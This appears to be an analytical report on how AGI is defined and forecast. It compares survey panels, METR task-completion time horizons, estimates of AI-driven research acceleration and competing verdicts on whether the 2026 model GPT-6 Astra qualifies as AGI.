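The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gets much closer to what people usually mean by AGI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, whose answers the organisers compare with those of the public. Superforecasters take part as well. In its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a commercially available AI system that

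- outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, as of 2025, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, and
- costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor.

These criteria remove much of the ambiguity. The human standard is high, and fixing it at 2025 levels keeps it from rising as professionals start to use AI. The cost limit is looser than in the surveys of AI researchers, which required machines to be cheaper than people, but Astra would still have exceeded it on ARC's games.

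The word "every" makes the criterion hard to meet. Suppose there were 100 such occupations, each with a 99 percent chance of meeting the standard by some year. If those chances were independent, the chance that all 100 had met it would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The true figure would be higher, because progress in one occupation usually comes with progress in others.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would come before 2100. If it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047. The experts' 2050 median assumes that AGI comes before 2100. Without that assumption, multiplying the two medians gives a 40 percent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance reaches 50 percent around 2057 if we draw a straight line between the published points.

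It would be hard to check whether AI had met this definition. GDPval needed professionals to write 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations, and it didn't try to identify the 90th-percentile worker in each. LEAP therefore asked for the probability that more than half of its panelists *will agree* that AGI exists. Their votes are easy to count, but a forecaster now has to predict her colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. If she expects a qualifying system in 2040 and thinks the others will take five years to accept it, she should answer 2045. It is also unclear who would be polled in 2050, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents the panel as a three-year project.

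Questions about a panel's future opinion are also easy to misreport. In its first wave, LEAP asked what percentage of panelists would pick slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. The average expert said that 23 percent would pick "rapid", and the institute at first published this as a 23 percent probability of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that exactly 23 percent of the panel will pick "rapid" thinks there is no chance that a majority will. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the mistake. The AGI question avoids this problem by asking directly for the probability of a majority.

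A footnote in the institute's summary of the eighth wave defines AGI differently, as arriving in the first year that a commercial system beats the best people at nearly all non-physical work. This raises the human standard from the 90th percentile to the very best but drops the cost limit and the requirement to succeed in every occupation, so either definition could be met first. The summary doesn't reconcile the two, but the detailed wording appears next to the forecasts and is more likely to be what panelists answered.

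### Checkable or meaningful

The criteria that are easiest to judge tend to be furthest from the idea that made people want a forecast. At one extreme, Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of releasing it. The question resolved "no" without anyone having to define AGI, but it was only about what a company would say. Aguirre and Barnett chose tasks that anyone could check, but those tasks lost much of their connection with generality as AI gained abilities in an unexpected order. LEAP's definition is more closely connected with generality, but it relies on a vote to decide whether AI has met it.

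Question writers can soften the trade-off. Barnett accepts a "sufficiently similar" demonstration, which allows for a different model car but gives the judge more to decide. Writers can also require only some of the tasks. If the weakly general AI question had required any three of Aguirre's four tasks, one odd task couldn't have kept it open, and a generous judge might have closed it in 2025. A strict judge could still have disputed whether the SAT and Loebner conditions were met.

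### Twenty years between two targets

The same LEAP panelists also forecast when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The evaluation group METR measures this *time horizon* by timing skilled people on the tasks. The median forecast was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The median forecast for AGI was 20 years later than this among experts and 19 years later among superforecasters.

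The choice of respondents can't explain much of that gap, because experts and superforecasters were only two or three years apart on either target. The question format understates the gap, since the 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Using the unconditional date of about 2057 widens it to 27 years.

The definition adds several requirements. AI must be able to do most of a job rather than one day's work, and in every non-physical occupation rather than only software. It must also beat a better worker, stay within a price limit and be commercially released, and the panel must agree. Even within software, it is uncertain how success on tasks carries over to a whole job. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which time horizon, if any, would make a leading AI company prefer AI to its human programmers.

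Another answer from the same wave suggests that these requirements matter. On average, experts gave AI a 35 percent chance of being at least a "technology of the millennium", comparable to agriculture, by 2040. Their forecasts imply only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). The comparison is rough because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, but it is consistent with experts thinking that AI could transform society without beating the 90th-percentile professional in every office occupation.

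Forecasts also depend heavily on beliefs about progress, as the software forecasts show without using any definition of AGI. When the survey began, the longest time horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The median forecast for eight hours was 2030, which implies that each doubling after 2026 takes two and a half to three years. The experts apparently expected progress to slow sharply, even though the target's definition stayed the same. If they expected a similar slowdown in law, accounting and management, it could account for much of the time they expect before AGI.

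These numbers can't show exactly how much of the 20 years comes from the definition and how much from beliefs about progress, because the time added by the definition's extra requirements depends on how fast a forecaster expects AI to meet them. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development could accept the same definition and expect AGI two years after AI can do eight-hour software tasks.

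The first evidence was against the slowdown. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR estimated that a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos model had a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to what experts expected by December. In July Clark reported that AI systems were completing week-long programming tasks, though that isn't the same as 80 percent success on METR's test. LEAP has not published a newer date for AGI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the ninth wave, covers catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions on AI, and the institute plans to devote the next wave to AI's benefits.

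## Milestones that avoid the term AGI

LEAP needed a panel's vote to settle whether AGI exists. Some forecasters prefer to drop the term and predict an economic upheaval, the automation of AI research, or the length of task a machine can complete. Defining human-level AI involves five choices: the reference human, the tasks, the aggregation rule, the conditions and the judge. These substitutes remove some of those choices, but none removes all five.

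### An effect as large as the industrial revolution

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky was deciding how much attention Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, should give AI. He cared much more about how many people AI would affect, and how deeply, than about whether it resembled a human mind. He therefore defined *transformative AI*, roughly, as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution (Karnofsky 2016, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Open Philanthropy later published a note stressing how large a change this is, because people also call much smaller changes transformative.

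This definition has no reference human, no list of tasks and no aggregation rule. A system that could only read papers and design experiments would qualify if it sped up science enough. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that terms like AGI direct attention to human-like or very general systems, although narrower ones might also transform society.

Somebody still has to judge whether the transition has happened, and that could take decades. A mill owner in 1780 could see that spinning had changed, but could not know that historians would compare the change with the invention of farming. The date also depends on adoption, since a system that governments banned would not cause the transition.

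Karnofsky accepted that this left a lot to judgment. He added a more detailed version, which any one of three kinds of system would meet:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI that could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, "and/or" more than half of its wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
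- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other AI technology that drives such a transition itself.

The second item again depends on tasks, an aggregation rule and a cost limit. It uses work as it was in 2016, which avoids the price-year problem in OpenAI's definition, but counting jobs can still give a different answer from counting wages. Since one item is enough, the milestone is reached when the *first* item is met, whereas a definition that requires every task is met only when AI can do the last one.

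Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on forecasting transformative AI replaced the historical comparison with a growth rate. It defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, or 20 to 30 percent a year, if people used it everywhere it was profitable. At 2.5 percent growth the economy doubles in 28 years, and at 25 percent in about three. Because the definition doesn't require people to actually adopt the software, growth statistics alone can't show whether it has been met. If regulators kept the software out of hospitals and growth stayed at 3 percent, someone would have to estimate what growth would have been without the restriction.

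Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, used a lower threshold, AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work, and noted that researchers hadn't agreed on a threshold. In 2018 they asked people at three AI conferences when AI systems would collectively be able to do various shares of people's paid tasks as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave even odds that AI would reach half of the tasks within 10 years, 90 percent within 25 years, and 99 percent within 50 years, twice as long as for 90 percent.

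Zhang and colleagues found no such effect when they compared "every task" with "over 90 percent", but the answers came from different surveys. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked the same people about all three shares, from lowest to highest, which probably made them think about the difference. Requiring one broadly capable system, instead of a collection of narrow ones, raised the median for 90 percent from 25 to 32.5 years and left the median for 99 percent unchanged.

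### Powerful, replacement and recursive AI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also dislikes the term AGI. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* uses "powerful AI" for a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can and work alone for days or weeks. It runs in millions of copies, each perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer.

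Amodei's description is much more specific than "human-level", especially about speed, tools and independence, but "smarter", "most" and "relevant" are still open to dispute. By late 2026 AI had proved theorems that would make any mathematician famous. Yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Whether powerful AI had arrived on Amodei's earliest date could therefore depend on whether it is judged by theorems or by a researcher's everyday work.

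*A Definition of AGI* keeps the term AGI but also defines several other kinds of AI that could come before or after it. *Replacement AI* does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, which makes human labor economically obsolete. *Recursive AI* carries out the whole process of AI research and development and produces markedly more advanced systems, all without human input. The paper also defines AI that can create pandemic pathogens, which a health ministry could prepare for without knowing when AGI will arrive.

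| Milestone | Reference human | Tasks | Aggregation rule | Conditions | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI, by its effect | none | none | none | people must adopt it | unnamed |
| Transformative AI, by growth | none | none | total world output | adoption wherever profitable | statisticians, if adoption follows |
| Powerful AI | Nobel Prize winner | intellectual work | "most" fields | speed, copies, tools, independence | unnamed |
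| Replacement AI | human workers | all work | "almost all" | better and cheaper | unnamed |
| Recursive AI | none | AI research and development | every stage | no human input | unnamed |

Recursive AI comes closest to a well-defined target, because it concerns one field and needs no comparison with a person. But its definition sets no deadline or budget, so a system that needed fifty years to build a better successor would qualify. Hardly anyone who worries about recursive AI has such a slow system in mind.

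### The time horizon, step by step

METR, the evaluation group whose time horizon LEAP asked about, measures ability on a continuous scale, so a forecaster can choose any threshold. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and explains the calculation in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a computer can score.
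2. It pays skilled people, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is normally the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.
3. It connects a model to tools through a harness and runs it six times on each task.
4. It fits a curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success at each length of task.
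5. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, or 80 percent for a stricter measure.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so we can write the chance of success as

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/H)ᵇ),

where *t* is the time people need, *H* is the 50 percent horizon, and *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, *p* is ½. For *p* to be 0.8, (t/H)ᵇ has to be ¼. If *b* is 1, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours therefore has an 80 percent horizon of 4 hours. Two people who quote "the time horizon" of the same model can differ by a factor of four because one wants a more reliable machine.

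The 50 percent is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have grown quickly. METR (2026) calculated in January that the 50 percent horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, but every 130.8 days since 2023. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In mid-January, Cotra had predicted that the record would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that was much too low.

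METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using a new set of tasks, some far longer than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

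### What a working week doesn't mean

The horizon measures how hard a task is, and METR warns against reading it as the time a model can work unattended. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. METR wants tasks that are hard to split, such as debugging a system in which each repair reveals a new fault.

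METR measures time horizons against contractors who know the field but have never seen the project. They need longer than an employee who works on it every day. A model with an eight-hour horizon can do what a new freelancer does in eight hours, which may take the regular employee much less time. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

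Most jobs are also messier than the tests. METR found that models did worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it. The November tests included some work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

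*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that difference may come from the extrapolation, but METR's cautions give reason to expect a large gap.

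Even on METR's own tasks, the doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few tasks were hard enough for it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were systematically off by as much as one person's times differ from another's. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

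### How much does the threshold matter?

A steady doubling time makes it possible to calculate how far a change of threshold moves the date. Suppose the horizon is now H₁ and doubles every D months. After *t* months it is H₁ × 2^(t/D). Setting that equal to a longer horizon, H₂, and solving for *t* gives

t = D × log₂(H₂/H₁).

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two horizons. The table starts from 3.1 hours, the 80 percent horizon that the Forecasting Research Institute reports for the Mythos preview in May 2026. It uses doubling times of four and seven months, close to METR's figures since 2023 and since 2019, respectively.

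| Threshold | Doublings from 3.1 hours | Wait if D = 4 | Wait if D = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (a working day) | 1.4 | 5.5 months | 10 months |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 5.8 | 23 months | 40 months |
| Difference | 4.4 | 17.5 months | 31 months |

If one person requires a machine to manage a month of work and another requires only a working day, their thresholds differ by a factor of 21. At the faster pace (D = 4), however, their dates are only a year and a half apart. Machines would reach the one-day threshold in October 2026, years before the LEAP experts' median of 2030. Disagreement about pace therefore matters more here than the choice of threshold.

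The same formula converts measurement errors into time. A factor of 2.3 in the human times is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster pace. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or almost 15 months. Naam's factor of 33 is five doublings, or 20 months, if horizons on real work also double every four months. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown more slowly than METR's trend predicts, so the delay is probably longer than 20 months.

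The choice of threshold matters much more for an ability that improves slowly. If the horizon for management or scientific judgment doubled every two years, going from a day to a month would take almost nine years. If it didn't grow at all, the machine would never reach a month. Where nobody has measured a doubling time, as with designing good evaluations, the formula can't be used. When a definition of AGI requires every ability, its date depends on the slowest doubling time, so two people whose forecasts for software differ by only a few months can still differ by decades about AGI.

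The formula also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, each doubling adds roughly the same difficulty. This is reassuring for thresholds of a day, but less so for a month, because there are few tasks of that length to check it on.

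Progress might also speed up. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10 percent less time than the one before, the working-month milestone would be about 18 months away instead of 23. The most likely cause of this is automated AI research, so forecasters have started to measure that research too.

### How much of AI research has AI automated?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had "led" 26 percent of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Interpreting this increase as progress toward recursive AI requires most of the same choices as defining AGI. One is how to define "led" in terms of who chose the experiment, who did it and who noticed the mistakes, given that people were still supervising. Another is whether the 26 percent is a share of projects, hours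 or value. A third is who judges, and Anthropic used ratings from its own models.

Google DeepMind reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. AI can write most of the code without speeding up research much. If writing code takes a fifth of a researcher's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the researcher gets through only 1.25 times as much work. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior executives, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

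Anthropic's headline figure was a share of work and Google DeepMind's was a rate of progress, so the two don't contradict each other. METR's outside estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress is a better comparison with Google DeepMind's figure. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

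This is the best public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but outsiders can check only part of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to become perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If output is the square root of their product and computing power stays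 the same, labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10, because easy ideas run out sooner when people work through them faster. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

That is hard to reconcile with the 26 percent. If Claude took over 26 percent of the work and people spent the time they saved on the rest, the same staff would get through 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as much. A tenfold speed-up would also require AI to greatly speed up the work that people still lead, and a count of what Claude "led" doesn't measure that gain.

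Controlled experiments don't rely on what staff say about themselves. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using a randomly assigned model. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study compared two models on one task, so it doesn't measure the speed-up over working without AI.

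Anthropic has nevertheless tied a safety threshold to the pace of progress. Its policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI has automated the research. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's report and thought Anthropic had already crossed it. One could object that 1.9 is below 2 and 1.4 is well below it, and that well-specified tasks are only part of "overall" progress.

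## The September 2026 claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Whether they were right depends on the definition of AGI, and the answer varies widely across the definitions in earlier sections.

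### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman's claims varied in strength. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he told reporters that the arrival of AGI "might be about this model". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He added that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the single big moment he once predicted.

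His strongest statement came on the launch call. When someone asked whether Astra was AGI, he replied, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He left others to judge for themselves, and OpenAI didn't officially call the model AGI.

The AGI Society links that last quotation to an interview with the newsletter Stratechery, but the interview doesn't contain it. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman said "we're into the AGI era now" but didn't commit to a particular model. He said it might have been the previous one, Astra or the next, but that with one of them OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold".

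An "AGI era" is also a looser idea than an AGI. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads the phrase as a historical claim and points out that the first smartphone began the smartphone era without having every feature of today's phones. On that reading, nobody can check the claim yet because it depends on what comes later.

Huang's claim was less qualified. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller's company, Crusoe, built OpenAI's data centre there. Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Nvidia's financial interest is a reason to want better evidence than Huang's word, though it doesn't make him wrong.

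Huang had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI had been achieved (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). His evidence then was the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). If he was right in March, AGI can't have arrived with Astra in September.

### Neither man named a definition

Several press reports included a definition of AGI in their coverage of Brockman's claim. Forlini added, in her own words, that OpenAI once defined AGI as a system that can do all economically valuable work at least as well as people. The Charter's definition uses "most" rather than "all", and "outperform" rather than "at least as well as". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* also gave the Charter's definition alongside the claim. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says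 AGI has arrived* (2026) gave OpenAI's looser wording, "generally smarter than humans", as background. Four days later, The Next Web stated that Brockman had used this wording and that it came from the Charter, but it comes from a different OpenAI page and appears in none of his quoted remarks.

The AGI Society found that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and their published remarks support this. At the briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to reporting that Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

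Brockman came closest to giving a criterion for AGI in the Stratechery interview, when the interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning. Brockman answered that the real question was whether a system behaves as you would expect of "a real AI", one that can learn from you and adapt to your needs. He considered it a detail whether the system does this by changing its weights or by writing notes. This standard is unrelated to economic value and does not specify how much learning would be enough.

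Brockman's phrase "most people's AGI threshold" would turn the question into an opinion poll, which Turing wanted to avoid in 1950. A poll can at least be checked, and the LEAP forecasters' question about AGI works in much the same way. But he was predicting the result of such a poll without citing one.

Critics can still fairly hold OpenAI to its Charter. Tech Trenches, a software developer's newsletter, points out that the Charter's definition of AGI remains in force and that neither the launch announcement nor the safety report gave a score for GDPval, OpenAI's own test of paid work. So OpenAI has not shown that Astra meets the definition, but that is a different complaint from saying that Brockman claimed it did.

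### Earlier arrivals

People had announced AGI, or something close to it, several times since 2023. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues at Microsoft argued that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete version of AGI. Their evidence was its range, from mathematics and programming to law and medicine. They called it incomplete because they found it poor at planning and largely unable to learn from experience, both of which were part of their definition of intelligence.

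Agüera y Arcas and Norvig dropped the qualification later that year, because language models could do many things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, reports that Agüera y Arcas still holds this view: "We got AGI when we started to have language." He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. To predict the next word of any text, a model has to learn a great deal about the world, so he thinks a machine that masters language has a way to learn everything else.

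Musser notes that this isn't true of people, who can lose language through brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. Even if he is right, "general" in his sense sets no minimum standard of competence.

The novelist Robin Sloan made a similar case in January 2026 in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*. Sloan (2026) wrote that generality had been achieved, although nobody would ever know exactly when AGI had arrived or whose model got there first. All of these announcements concern models older and weaker than Astra. If any of them is right, Astra is a better AGI than its predecessors, but its launch wasn't the arrival of AGI.

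### The argument in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) set out a fuller argument in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal *Nature* seven months before Astra. It has roughly four steps:

1. General intelligence means having enough breadth and depth of ability, and people are the standard examples. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like mind or superhuman skill. Einstein couldn't speak Mandarin, and nobody holds that against his intelligence.
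2. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they do. No single test is decisive, but evidence adds up, and the same kind of evidence should count for machines.
3. Language models have passed a Turing test, reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solved doctoral exam problems and helped with real research and programming.
4. The usual objections (models have no bodies, need too much data, make things up) concern things that general intelligence doesn't require, or faults that people have as well.

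They conclude that current models already have general intelligence. The third step was strong in February and is stronger now. Most critics would reject the first step. For example, a critic who thinks efficient learning is part of intelligence can accept all the evidence in the third step and still reject the conclusion.

The second step has a less obvious weakness, which is that the same achievements are weaker evidence about a machine's untested abilities than about a person's. We can infer a lot about a person from a few good answers because human abilities tend to go together. Machines' abilities often don't, as GPT-5's zero for memory storage showed, so we need more tests to infer as much about a machine.

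There is also no numerical threshold for "enough". The argument is a reasonable defence of calling current models AGI, but we can't use it to determine whether GPT-4, GPT-5 or Astra was the first to have enough.

### What the critics wanted from Astra

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched *all* human cognitive abilities. He was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but one such failure refutes the claim that Astra is AGI only under a definition that requires every ability, and Chen and colleagues explicitly reject that requirement.

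Ben Goertzel, who helped establish the term "AGI", has a different complaint. He told Musser that when he used Astra, it did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. This compares Astra with one experienced AI researcher, which is a high standard. It also doesn't show how many of his abilities Astra shares, which is what matters for a definition of AGI.

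Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to the amount of data and computing power used. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than people, would have read much less and would learn and reason much better. His objection about data has the same basis as Chollet's definition, which includes efficiency in learning. But a machine that met all these conditions would be well beyond human level, so they are odd conditions for AGI.

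The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus pointed to ten tasks he had drawn up for a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027.

Six of the tasks are within reach of competent people in the right line of work:

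- follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and summarise it accurately
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write a persuasive legal brief without made-up cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language

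A seventh task, turning any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check, takes a specialist. The other three are writing a Pulitzer-quality book, writing an Oscar-quality screenplay, and making a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery, all with little or no human help.

According to the AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage regard success on at least eight of the tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. A system that did the first seven perfectly would still need one more, which would take a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. Hardly any human could pass. Forrester is right that some of these tasks look more like superintelligence. Its charge that Marcus moved the goalposts is weaker, because the bet dates from 2024, before both *A Definition of AGI* and Astra, although he did help write that paper, which sets a less demanding standard, and did turn to the bet when Astra came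 out.

Astra's published results are directly relevant to only two of the ten tasks. With the better harness, it played ARC's unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people, but these simple grid games are a small sample for a task that covers "almost any" video game. According to OpenAI, Astra also formalised and verified a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society points out that a different, more capable OpenAI model produced that solution, so someone judging the Nobel task could credit any discovery to that model, but not to Astra.

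### Twenty-seven verdicts

On 10 September, the AGI Society compared Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence. For Turing's imitation game, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models. The table below extends the comparison to the main definitions in the earlier sections. "Undecidable" means that the definition leaves out something a judge would need, so more testing wouldn't settle whether Astra meets it.

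| Definition | Verdict on Astra | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: breadth | Met | The chatbots of 2023 already met it |
| Chen and colleagues: enough breadth and depth | Met | They accepted weaker models |
| DeepMind's Emerging AGI | Met | ChatGPT had this rating in 2023 |
| Forrester's stage one | Met | Barely, in Forrester's own judgement |
| Simon: any work that a man can do | Not met | Nursing is one of many jobs it can't do |
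| High-level machine intelligence | Not met | It cost about 27 times as much as people on ARC's games |
| Full automation of labor | Not met | It can't replace surgeons or electricians |
| LEAP's AGI | Not met | It failed most freelance projects, and the standard is 90 percent of tasks in every office occupation |
| Replacement AI | Not met | Physical work counts |
| Recursive AI | Not met | Older models helped to supervise its training, but people ran it |
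| Turing's imitation game | Not tested | The evidence is from earlier models |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Not tested | It needs a robot and a stranger's kitchen |
| DeepMind's Competent AGI | Not tested | Nobody has agreed the list of tasks or measured skilled adults on it |
| AGI score of 100 percent | Not tested | Memory storage is the likeliest failure |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Not tested | No single system has a published result on all four tasks |
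| Metaculus, general AI | Not tested | It needs a two-hour Turing test and a model car |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten | Not tested | Most of the tasks need human judges |
| Gubrud: rivals the brain | Undecidable | No common unit for brains and computers |
| Goertzel and Pennachin | Undecidable | "Variety" and "reasonable" have no thresholds |
| Nilsson's employment test | Undecidable | No fraction of jobs counts as human level |
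| Universal intelligence | Undecidable | The scale has no human mark |
| ARC Prize: any skill, as efficiently | Undecidable | It matched people in moves but not in dollars |
| OpenAI's Charter | Undecidable | GDPval tasks would probably give a yes, whole freelance projects a no |
| OpenAI: generally smarter than humans | Undecidable | Which humans, and smarter at what? |
| The 2023 contract: able to earn about $100 billion | Undecidable | Someone would have to estimate future profits |
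| Transformative AI | Undecidable | Its effects will take years to judge |
| Powerful AI | Undecidable | Theorems and everyday office work give different answers |

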